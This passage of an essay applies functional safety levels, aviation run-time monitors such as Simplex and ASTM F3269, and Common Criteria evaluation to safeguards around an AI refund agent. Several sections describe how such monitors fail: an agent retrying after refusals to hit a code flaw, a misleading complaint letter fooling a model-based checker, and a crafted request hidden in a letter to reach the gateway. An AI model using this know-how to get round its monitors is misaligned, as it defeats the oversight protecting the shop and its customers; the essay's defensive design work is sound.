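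IEC 61508 does not specify how reliable any particular function must be, so the shop has to decide how often it could tolerate the cap failing.

### Two ways to count failures

The standard measures failure in two ways, depending on how often the safeguard has to act. Both measures count dangerous failures, in which the safeguard can no longer perform its safety function, and leave out cases where it fails closed.

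| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure each time it has to act | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. The low-demand measure applies when a safeguard has to act no more than once a year, as an emergency shutdown might. The hourly measure applies when a safeguard has to act more often or continuously.

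The refund cap needs the hourly measure because the risk depends on how often the limiter breaks. On busy days customers may be owed more than $1,000, so the agent could try to exceed the cap several times a week. If the limiter breaks on Monday, the agent may exceed the cap by Wednesday, before anyone has found the fault.

A year has 8,760 hours. If the shop tolerates one dangerous failure in 100 years, the target is

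1 / (100 × 8,760) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour,

which falls in the SIL 1 band. The table gives other tolerances, with the average yearly loss if each failure costs $49,000.

| Tolerated dangerous failures | Per hour | Level | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Below SIL 1 | $4,900 |
| One in 100 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | $490 |
| One in 1,000 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | $49 |
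| One in 10,000 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 | $4.90 |

Reducing failures from one in 100 years to one in 10,000 years saves the shop about $485 a year, which pays for very little engineering. If the same kind of limiter controlled how fast an agent could open valves in a water plant, SIL 3 might be well worth its cost. The best argument for integrity levels is that they give the shop a reason to stop spending at a point where a water company would have reason to continue.

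A quieter shop would use the low-demand measure. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula

PFDavg = h / d,

where PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, *h* is the tolerable rate of harmful events and *d* is how often the safeguard has to act. If the agent reaches the cap once in five years and the shop tolerates one failure in 100 years, the limiter may fail on 0.01 / 0.2 = 5 per cent of those occasions, which is SIL 1 again. For an agent that reaches the cap every day, the formula would give 0.01 / 365, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and suggest SIL 4. That is far too strict for the same tolerance. The formula counts every excess payout as a separate harmful event, but one broken limiter can cause dozens before somebody repairs it.

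The two measures are easy to confuse. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the per-demand bands under a heading that says "per hour". Taken literally, that heading would allow a SIL 3 safeguard to fail dangerously as often as once every six weeks. A buyer who sees a SIL on a data sheet should check which measure the vendor used.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, but buyers also tend to read it as the grade of a product. The refund cap depends on several parts, whose failure rates add up. If five parts share the target of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ equally, each may fail at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. Suppose the shop instead buys five parts that each fail 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, within the SIL 1 band. Together they fail 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once every four and a half years, too often even for SIL 1. IEC therefore lets manufacturers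 apply the standard to part of a safety function but does not give that part a final SIL.

### Faults that have no failure rate

Failure rates suit hardware because electronic components wear out or suffer random upsets at rates engineers can estimate. A single flipped bit in memory can turn a stored daily total of $990 into $478, and the agent could then pay out another $522. Engineers can keep a second copy of the total and refuse refunds when the copies differ. They can estimate how many such errors the comparison catches and include that when calculating the failure rate.

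Almost all the refund agent's safeguards are code, though, and code fails because somebody made a mistake, not because it wears out. Functional safety engineers call this a systematic failure: one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation can remove. An example is the token bucket that allows twenty refunds in an hour instead of ten. Neither better servers nor a second copy of the same limiter would fix it.

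IEC 61508 therefore has separate requirements against design faults. IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets engineers claim that a function has met its target failure rate if they have met all the standard's requirements, including those on how they specified, built and checked the function.

The software part of the standard covers each stage of that work. Engineers write a safety specification and a validation plan before they design the software. They then design the architecture, write the code, test the modules separately and together, test the software on its hardware, and validate the result. They also need a procedure for later changes. For the refund limiter, a reviewer should ask at the specification stage whether "ten refunds an hour" means any sixty minutes or each clock hour. Asking this would expose the token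 bucket's settings before anybody wrote code. The new edition also moves the analysis of software failures forward to the architecture stage, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). For the limiter, reviewers should ask then what happens if the payments service's reply gets lost.

The required methods become stricter as the level rises. Systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4, describes how well a component's development guards against design faults. An SC 3 component is sufficiently protected against design faults for use in a SIL 3 function, but the hardware still has to meet its failure rate and someone has to assess the complete function. Vendors often blur the difference between SC and SIL, which the new edition clarifies.

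A vendor that uses every method for SIL 3 may claim less than one dangerous failure in about 1,100 years, even though nobody has measured that rate in its software. For code, the number mostly reflects how rigorously people worked, and it is unclear whether anyone could demonstrate that rate against a capable AI system. But leaving software design errors out of a safety analysis can be worse. The maker of the Therac-25 did this, so nothing in its analysis prompted anyone to look for them.

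### Splitting a requirement, reusing a part, trusting a tool

ISO 26262 adapts functional safety to road vehicles. It uses its own scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Three of its ideas would help people who build safeguards for AI agents.

Engineers can split a demanding requirement between two independent parts and develop each to a lower level. In ISO 26262, for example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the engineers have to show that one cause won't defeat both. Splitting relaxes only the requirements against design faults. The target for random hardware failures still applies to the two parts together. IEC 61508 similarly lets two sufficiently independent components together count as one grade higher in systematic capability.

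The shop could split responsibility for the $1,000 cap between its own limiter and an account cap that the payments company enforces. The two are plausibly independent, because different people wrote the software and it runs on different machines. The limit of ten refunds an hour can't serve as one of the two parts, because ten refunds of $5,000 would satisfy it. Nor can a second copy of the shop's limiter, which would contain the same mistakes. The shop would need evidence of independence, and the revised IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC.

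Car-parts makers often develop a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The maker writes down the safety requirements and conditions it is assuming, then develops the component to meet them. The carmaker later checks each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the component or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

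A gateway vendor is in the same position, since it doesn't know the shop. The shop has to verify the vendor's assumptions of use, such as those about the counter store and the clock, before it relies on the certificate. In IEC 61508, the corresponding document is the safety manual for a "compliant item". An annex in the 2025 draft of the standard's software part covers what such a manual must contain for software and how the maker must justify its claims. A gateway vendor could adopt this format now, even if it never sought a SIL.

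Development tools need scrutiny too, because a faulty compiler can put errors into correct code. Under ISO 26262, engineers assess whether a tool could introduce or miss a safety-related error, and how likely they would be to notice. If they would almost certainly notice, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise they need evidence that it works, for instance from tests of the tool or an assessment of how its makers developed it. The new edition of IEC 61508 adds an annex of requirements for such tools.

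For the refund agent, one important tool is the program that translates written rules into the form that the policy engine reads. Suppose it drops a decimal point and converts $1,000.00 into $100,000. If the same tool also generates the tests, the tests will also use $100,000 as the limit and miss the error. A separate test that tries to bring the day's total to $1,001 would catch it, so people wouldn't need to trust the tool as much.

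An AI coding assistant that helps write the limiter also counts as a development tool. Few engineers could qualify one as they would a compiler, because the same request can produce different code. They can treat its output as an untrusted draft and apply every review and test required at the limiter's integrity level. This approach works only if people or separately qualified tools do the checking.

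### Safeguards that contain machine learning

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its revision is nearly finished. IEC has scheduled voting on the final text to close on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Two companion documents deal with AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply the requirements. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

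TR 5469 sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how well engineers can assess it. There are three technology classes:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, which engineers can identify.
- Class III covers AI for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

The report expects deep-learning models to fall into Class II or Class III.

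How much this matters depends on the model's role. If a classifier inside the gateway can approve a refund that the fixed rules would have stopped, it performs part of the safety function, and the report puts it at Usage Level A1. According to the report, no adequate set of methods is known for a Class III model at that level. The draft of IEC 61508-1 likewise applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440, but makes no such provision for Class III software. Its integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs Class III software.

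A classifier that can only add refusals fits Usage Level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. The shop shouldn't use such a classifier to justify a weaker limiter behind it.

It is less obvious which usage level applies to the agent's own model. Level D is for AI that has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated it well enough, as with the report's example of a sandbox. Existing functional safety methods then suffice, even if the AI itself is Class III. But the report's example of Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the refund agent does this when it keeps asking for money. The hourly measure is already based on frequent attempts, so a more persistent agent does not change the target for hardware failures. The shop could therefore argue for Level D, but only if the number of requests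 can't overload the limiter or expose a flaw in its code, and that condition is hard to meet.

Engineers may also use one AI system to monitor another. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition says they should then consider how independent the monitor is. If the shop builds its refund classifier on the same language model as the agent, a misleading complaint letter may fool both.

TS 22440 should be useful even to organizations that keep machine learning out of their safeguards. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the specification's first part also covers non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe, a description that fits the refund gateway almost exactly.

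### Little practice with agents so far

Engineers have decades of experience applying functional safety to industrial machinery, but very little applying it to agents that use tools. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on how to validate such agents, including 262 papers from 4,767 screened records. The largest group, 105 papers, concerned how agents behave. Only 14 concerned temporal validity, or whether evidence about a system stays true as its memory, software and surroundings change. This is indirect evidence, because neither group corresponds to functional safety and the review counts papers without grading their quality. Still, IEC 61508 requires engineers to keep their evidence valid through operation and modification, and researchers have hardly begun to study how to do this for agents.

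In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They propose a shared assurance framework like the graded certification used in aviation and car engineering, and say the field has yet to build one.

Mirto and colleagues also explain why classical testing works poorly for agents. An agent can take different actions from the same starting point, goals such as "act helpfully" are vague, and many failures come from interactions between components. These are good reasons not to assign a SIL to the refund agent itself, but they apply much less to its limiter. Given the same request, settings and stored total, the limiter should always return the same answer, and "no more than $1,000 a day" is precise once somebody defines the day. Functional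 safety methods could therefore work for the safeguard long before anyone can apply them to the agent. Failures between components can still occur, so the SIL has to apply to the whole function.

### Faults and opponents

The main objection to safety integrity levels is that they assume failures come from faults such as a worn-out chip, not from an opponent who could time a failure to do the most damage.

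Suppose the limiter's code contains a flaw that one request in 100 million would trigger. At 100 requests a day, the shop would expect to see it about once in 2,700 years, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the agent responds to a refusal by sending ten randomly varied requests a second, it should hit the flaw in about 116 days. The same code now has an hourly rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, far too high even for SIL 1. An agent that learns from each refusal could take much less time. The shop can stop the agent after a few refusals and call a person, which prevents blind repetition, but a well-chosen first attempt could still trigger the flaw.

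The standard requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard analysis. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, they have to protect against it throughout the life cycle. For the detailed requirements, the standard refers them to other standards, chiefly IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. That series defines four security levels based on the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation, from casual or accidental violations at Level 1 to sophisticated attackers with extensive resources at Level 4.

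So the functional safety answer is to coordinate separate safety and security assessments. This is reasonable, but it means that a SIL certificate alone is little evidence that a safeguard can resist attack. IEC 61508 does not cover the precautions that stop unauthorised people from interfering with a safeguard. An assessor could correctly find that a limiter meets SIL 3 even if anyone in the company can edit the file that sets its cap. A buyer also needs security evidence, and industry has a market for it. In August 2026 the certification scheme ISASecure launched a security certificate for high-criticality industrial components (Automation World, *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components*, 2026).

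Both assessments could miss an agent that keeps retrying after a refusal, because it is neither a random fault nor an intruder. The safety analyst can address this by listing the agent's retries as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the risk assessment has to cover anyway.

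## The case for certifying a monitor and leaving the model uncertified

Functional safety offers a way to grade the refund limiter but no accepted way to grade the agent behind it. Aviation engineers have faced a similar mismatch for decades. They let an uncertified component fly the aircraft while a certified one monitors it and takes over before anything goes wrong. They call this run-time assurance because part of the evidence for safety comes from checks made during the flight.

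Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes an autopilot certified to the highest software level that takes commands from a guidance system too complex to certify to that level. The flight control system as a whole still has to meet the highest level. Sha's other example is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Nobody can verify the refund agent's model either, so the monitor has to keep the agent's actions safe whatever the model outputs.

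### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the general design, called Simplex, in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, a monitor and a switch. In each control cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
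2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to, and checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it couldn't, the switch passes on the simple controller's command instead.

Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one part and gains the features of the other.

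Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, and a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. The component then reads through the list once to check the order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

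Flight commands are harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The monitor therefore checks whether the command would leave the aircraft in a condition that the simple controller can handle, which is easier to determine. The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

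### Acting while there is still a way out

The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still prevent a failure. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet from the smaller set in which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can't stop it in time.

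For a car at speed *v*, at distance *d* from the wall, with brakes that slow it at rate *a*, the safe states are those where

v² ≤ 2ad.

A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that detects a wall perfectly, but only from 10 metres away, can't prevent the crash. Delays add to the distance needed. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, and if the brakes take half a second to engage, it travels another 10. The monitor then has to trigger the brakes at least 37 metres from the wall.

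To prove that Simplex works, suppose the system starts in *S*, the set of recoverable states. If the complex controller's command would keep the system in *S*, the switch passes it on. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by the definition of *S* it keeps the system in *S*. So the system never leaves *S*. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification.

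The proof depends on an accurate prediction and a working monitor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the monitor and the fallback must both run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one ends the protection. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* runs the normal and trusted software in separate environments on one processor to protect against attacks as well.

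The refund limiter already performs the Simplex check when it tests whether the next refund would take the day's reserved total past the $1,000 cap. Its fallback is to refuse the refund, which leaves the total unchanged. Every total up to the cap is therefore recoverable, and the limiter needs no safety margin below it.

This works only because the limiter counts reserved money. If it counted only completed payments, a total of $900 would appear to be within the limit even when two approved refunds of $60 were still in the queue and would bring it to $1,020.

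### How the monitor takes over the certification burden

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets five levels according to the worst effect that a software failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin |
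| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin |
| E | No effect on safety |

Higher DO-178C levels require engineers to meet more objectives and other people to check more of their work. Unlike a SIL, a DO-178C level has no failure rate attached. A machine-learned function that could crash an aircraft would need Level A, and its developers usually couldn't produce the evidence that level requires.

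ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers an alternative. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones that contain "complex functions", meaning functions not developed to accepted aviation standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, write in *ASTM F3269* that the designer first works out what level the complex function would need. The monitor, switch and fallback that bound the function must then meet that level, but the function itself can stay uncertified. If the function would have needed Level A, the designer still has to do Level A work, but on much smaller parts.

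The standard's elements correspond to parts of the refund agent as follows.

| Element in F3269 | What ASTM requires | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | No assurance level of its own | Model and harness |
| Input manager | Checks data for range and consistency before the other parts use them | Gateway code that reads the request, the counter and the clock |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that will take the system out of its safe state | Policy engine and rate limiter |
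| Switch | Obeys only the monitor and has exactly one source of output at any time | The point where the gateway releases a request to the credential broker |
| Recovery function | Is ready when selected and keeps the output within bounds | Refusal |
| Predefined bounds | Crossing them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement | $1,000 a day, ten refunds an hour, one network address |
| Trigger threshold | Leaves time for detection, switching and recovery | The next refund would cross a bound |

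ASTM also requires the designer to list the situations that some monitor can detect and the situations that some fallback can handle. The system may operate only in situations on both lists. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must fill any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there. If the refund limiter can't convert currencies, for example, a refund in euros falls outside its coverage and the gateway should refuse it.

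ASTM warns designers not to use the method to excuse a badly designed complex function. For example, a model that confuses its orders could spend the day's $1,000 by noon. The cap would hold, but every customer with a valid claim that afternoon would be refused.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to pull up. A computer rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

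Hobbs and colleagues tell this story to introduce the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The uncertified controller is the pilot. The monitor continually predicts the path a recovery would take and triggers the fallback if that path comes too close to the terrain. The fallback is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots already knew it from training.

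According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because the company updated its page later. Both organisations helped to develop the system and may have reason to overstate its success, but it is hard to exaggerate how many pilots survived and how many aircraft were recovered.

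The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They worried that pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them without cause, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery counts as free of nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

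This rule matters to shops because staff who see a gateway block valid refunds will look for a way around it, and may give the agent a second route to the payments service. Unlike vaguer rules, the three hard limits cause little trouble of this kind, because the gateway can let the agent go right up to each limit and still stop it in time.

Two other features of Auto GCAS would be dangerous in a gateway. The pilot can turn the system off, and it fails open, meaning that it doesn't intervene if a supporting subsystem has failed. That makes sense when a trained pilot is flying and a wrong intervention can cause a crash, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The refund gateway should fail closed, and the agent must not be able to turn it off.

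The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. Missing one in fifty is excellent for a pilot's backup, but as a failure rate on demand it would reach only SIL 1. Auto GCAS shows that a simple monitor can rescue a complex controller from its mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor can ensure safety on its own when the controller keeps making them.

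### Regulators and machine-learned functions

When ASTM published the standard in 2021, it said there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones that contain complex functions. Nagarajan and colleagues write that aviation authorities at the time required the traditional route, in which every component must be assured separately.

Regulators' staff took part in the work. Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contributed an example in which an autopilot keeps learning during flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a monitor switches control to a conventional recovery function. The pilot is the second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. His contribution shows that someone at the FAA thought the design worth developing, but it doesn't commit the agency to approving such an autopilot.

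The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a "specific" category of drone flights, whose requirements depend on the mission's risk. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a monitor can reduce that risk. In a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, the monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. The monitor limits where the drone goes without affecting how well it flies, much as an egress control limits an agent's connections.

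These examples make monitors a plausible route to approval for machine-learned functions. They don't establish what either agency would accept today, so an applicant would first have to agree with the agency on what evidence to provide.

### Actions that can't be undone

ASTM lets a monitor watch either the complex function's commands or the behaviour of the whole aircraft. The second option works because a slightly wrong command usually leaves time to correct the aircraft's path. A software agent's mistake may leave no time for correction. If the agent emails a customer list to a stranger, no later command can bring the list back, so the monitor has to check requests for actions like that before they are carried out.

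The refund caps pass this test because the gateway checks the total before it releases the money. Faults that show up only later, such as refunds to people who never bought anything, are harder to handle. One response is staged commitment, in which the gateway approves an action provisionally and carries it out after a delay, during which someone can cancel it.

Suppose the gateway holds every refund for 24 hours, and from the start of Monday the agent issues $1,000 a day in refunds for false claims. If the shop notices on Monday, it can cancel them all and lose nothing. If it notices at the end of Wednesday, Monday's and Tuesday's refunds have already been paid, and it loses $2,000 instead of $3,000. The delay saves at most one day's refunds, so it helps only if somebody or something examines them during that day.

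The delay works well for refunds, because few customers will mind waiting until the next day, and for bulk emails and file deletions. It doesn't suit an agent that has to answer customers in a live chat or respond to a failing pump. The shop also has to rely on the cancellation mechanism as another safeguard.

### When refusal does harm

Refusing an action is the digital equivalent of stopping a vehicle, and it is safe only if the system can remain in its current state. A car can stop and a helicopter can hover or land, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so engineers sometimes have it fly in a circle instead.

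Suppose a customer waiting for a replacement kettle decides she wants a refund instead. The agent cancels the replacement and requests a $62 refund, but the gateway blocks it because the day's total is already $970. She now has neither the replacement nor a refund, even though every part of the system worked to its specification.

The gateway here lacks what Hobbs and colleagues call "viability", which requires that no permitted action remove the last safe option. It could provide viability by reserving the $62 before letting the agent cancel the replacement. If the reservation fails, the replacement still ships. Engineers can ensure viability for short, familiar tasks by listing the steps and working out a safe exit from each.

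They can't do it for an agent that administers servers and makes its own plans, because nobody can list every half-finished state a refusal might leave the system in. ASTM's coverage rule would forbid such an agent from operating wherever it has no tested fallback. Few companies would welcome that, but it is the right restriction where a half-finished task could hurt someone.

Another fallback is to hand the task to a person, as aviation does. The person has to be available and act quickly enough. A member of staff can handle a refund request the next day, but a decision about a chemical valve can't wait that long.

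### Limits that nobody can measure

The monitor needs a boundary that it can calculate. It can check "No more than $1,000 a day" by comparing the day's total with the limit, but "Don't mislead customers" provides no number to compare, and certifying the monitor won't supply one. *Certified Control* (2021) states that a monitor can serve as a trusted base only if engineers isolate it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety.

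A designer might use a second language model to judge whether a message is misleading. Under the rule that Nagarajan and colleagues state, the second model would need the assurance level that the first couldn't reach, so the designer would face the original problem again. The two models may also make the same mistakes, which is why *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

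A better reply follows Sha's sorting example and makes the agent supply something easy to check. The gateway can't judge whether a customer's complaint is honest, but it can require an order number, look up the order, and confirm that the refund goes to the card used for the order and doesn't exceed the price. A hostile model could still refund a customer who has no complaint, but it couldn't invent a customer. The shop now has to trust its order database, which is a reasonable tradeoff for preventing a large class of fraud.

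This method limits the damage an agent can do but does not improve the agent's judgement. A certified monitor offers very little protection when the harm comes from the judgement itself, as with bad medical advice.

### Harm from permitted steps

An agent could change a customer's email address, mark her parcel as lost, and issue store credit that someone else could then claim. The shop may permit each step individually, so a monitor that checks one request at a time would pass all three.

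Simplex can handle sequences of actions as long as the state its monitor tracks includes everything that matters. For the car, distance and speed are enough, however the car reached them. For a software agent, the danger may depend on what it did an hour ago, so the monitor needs an event history like the one in Strands Box. The shop could then forbid store credit for a week after a change of email address.

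Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions are useful, but somebody has to think of each one. An agent with 30 tools has 900 possible ordered pairs of actions and 27,000 ordered triples, even ignoring the arguments passed to each tool. Most are harmless, and nobody will review them all. A certifier can confirm that the gateway enforces the rules it has been given, but has no comparable way to show that no rule is missing.

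The limit should therefore apply to the outcome where possible. The email-address rule stops only the one fraud that somebody foresaw. The $1,000 cap, if it also counts store credit, covers all 27,000 triples and any longer sequence, because every way of giving money away counts toward it.

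## The case for security evaluation against an attacker

The $1,000 cap holds only while the gateway that enforces it works, and the program that the gateway contains may try to break it. Security evaluators ask what an attacker would need to defeat a safeguard, and they want the certificate to state what kind of attacker the safeguard can withstand. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by may not stop a thief with bolt cutters and five minutes, so a buyer needs to know which of the two the testers had in mind.

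### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Many formal evaluations of this kind follow Common Criteria, an international standard that governments have used since about 2000. The vendor first defines the part that evaluators will examine, called the target of evaluation. It then usually picks a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one class of product, such as smartcards. Next it writes a security target, a document describing what the product protects, against whom, under which assumptions and how.

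*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a process in which a private testing laboratory checks the vendor's evidence against the security target, tests the product independently and looks for vulnerabilities. A national certification body then issues the certificate based on the laboratory's work.

The vendor can choose among seven packages of evidence, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs).

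| Level | Main evidence, each level adding to the one before | Attacker the product has to resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the product's functions | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design, and the developer's own tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller tests, and checks on how the developer works | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a semi-formal notation | Moderate |
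| EAL6 | More rigorous design evidence and more thorough analysis | High |
| EAL7 | Formal, mathematical description of the design | High |

A high level means that the evaluators saw a lot of evidence for whatever the vendor promised, even if it promised too little.

The last column comes from the vulnerability analysis. Evaluators look for ways to break the product and give each attack points for five things that the attacker would need. Version 3.1 of the evaluation manual uses these values:

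| What the attacker needs | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for the vendor's most closely held secrets |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is hard to get |
| Equipment | 0 for an ordinary computer | 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment |

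An attack's total score is its attack potential. A product resists a basic attacker if every attack that would work scores at least 10. The thresholds for the stronger grades are 14, 20 and 25. A product fails a grade if even one working attack scores below the threshold, however high the others score.

### A security target for the refund gateway

No protection profile for AI tool gateways appears to exist, so a vendor would have to start from the standard's general catalogue. That catalogue already has requirements for quotas, reliable timestamps, detecting repeated requests and staying secure after a failure. A short security target might look like this:

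| Part of the document | Refund gateway |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | One named version of the gateway, policy engine, rate limiter and credential broker |
| What it protects | The shop's refund money and the payments key |
| Attacker | The agent's model, or anyone who controls what the model reads, sending any request at any time |
| Threats | Paying out more than the caps allow, reusing an approval, changing the policy, overloading the limiter |
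| Assumptions | The clock is right, the counter store checks and adds in one step, and no other route to the payments service exists |
| Functions | Reserve money before paying, recognise repeats, fail closed, and let only named staff change the caps |
| Evidence | EAL4, with the vulnerability analysis raised to resist a high attack potential |

The assumptions row is the first to read because the laboratory takes the assumptions as true. If the vendor also assumed that only trusted software sends requests to the gateway, the laboratory would have no reason to try hostile requests. It could then certify the gateway without testing it against the one attacker the shop cares about.

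*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluators treated its network interface as always trusted, and so probably never tested it. The justification in the certification report was that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to the local network.

### How an AI system would score

The five factors in Common Criteria were chosen with human attackers in mind, and three of them offer little protection against an AI agent. The agent needs only an ordinary computer, may know an open-source gateway's code from its training, and has the shop's permission to send requests all day.

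The remaining factors are time and expertise. If an expert would need six months to find a flaw in the gateway, working from public code on a test copy, the time scores 17 and the expertise 6. The total is 23, so the gateway resists a moderate attacker, as EAL5 requires. If somebody instead runs 100 copies of an equally skilled AI system and the work divides evenly, the search takes less than two days. The time then scores 1 and the total falls to 7, which means the gateway no longer resists even a basic attacker.

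Expertise may not add many points either. The scale awards points for it because experts are scarce, but they aren't scarce for anyone who can rent an AI system with an expert's skills. An evaluator who scored that attacker as a layman would bring the total down to 1.

Real searches rarely divide so neatly, and an AI system may lack the expert's skill. But the example shows that a product's grade can fall even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers' labour has become cheaper.

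The refund agent is more constrained than this. It has no spare computers, and the shop can limit its attempts. If staff stop the agent after five refusals a day, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts would take about five and a half years. An outsider can get around this limit by searching for the flaw on a private copy of the gateway, then hiding the finished request in a complaint letter, so that the agent has to send it only once. Evaluators should therefore grade the gateway against the outsider and treat the stop rule as extra protection.

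A buyer can't tell from a total of 23 points what resources the attacker had. The security target would be more useful if it stated which AI system was used, how many copies ran, how long they ran, and whether they had the source code. A laboratory could run that test, and a reader two years later could see how much attackers had improved since.

### The nearest certified products

Three kinds of certified product come close to the parts around an agent, and each solves a narrower problem than the shop has.

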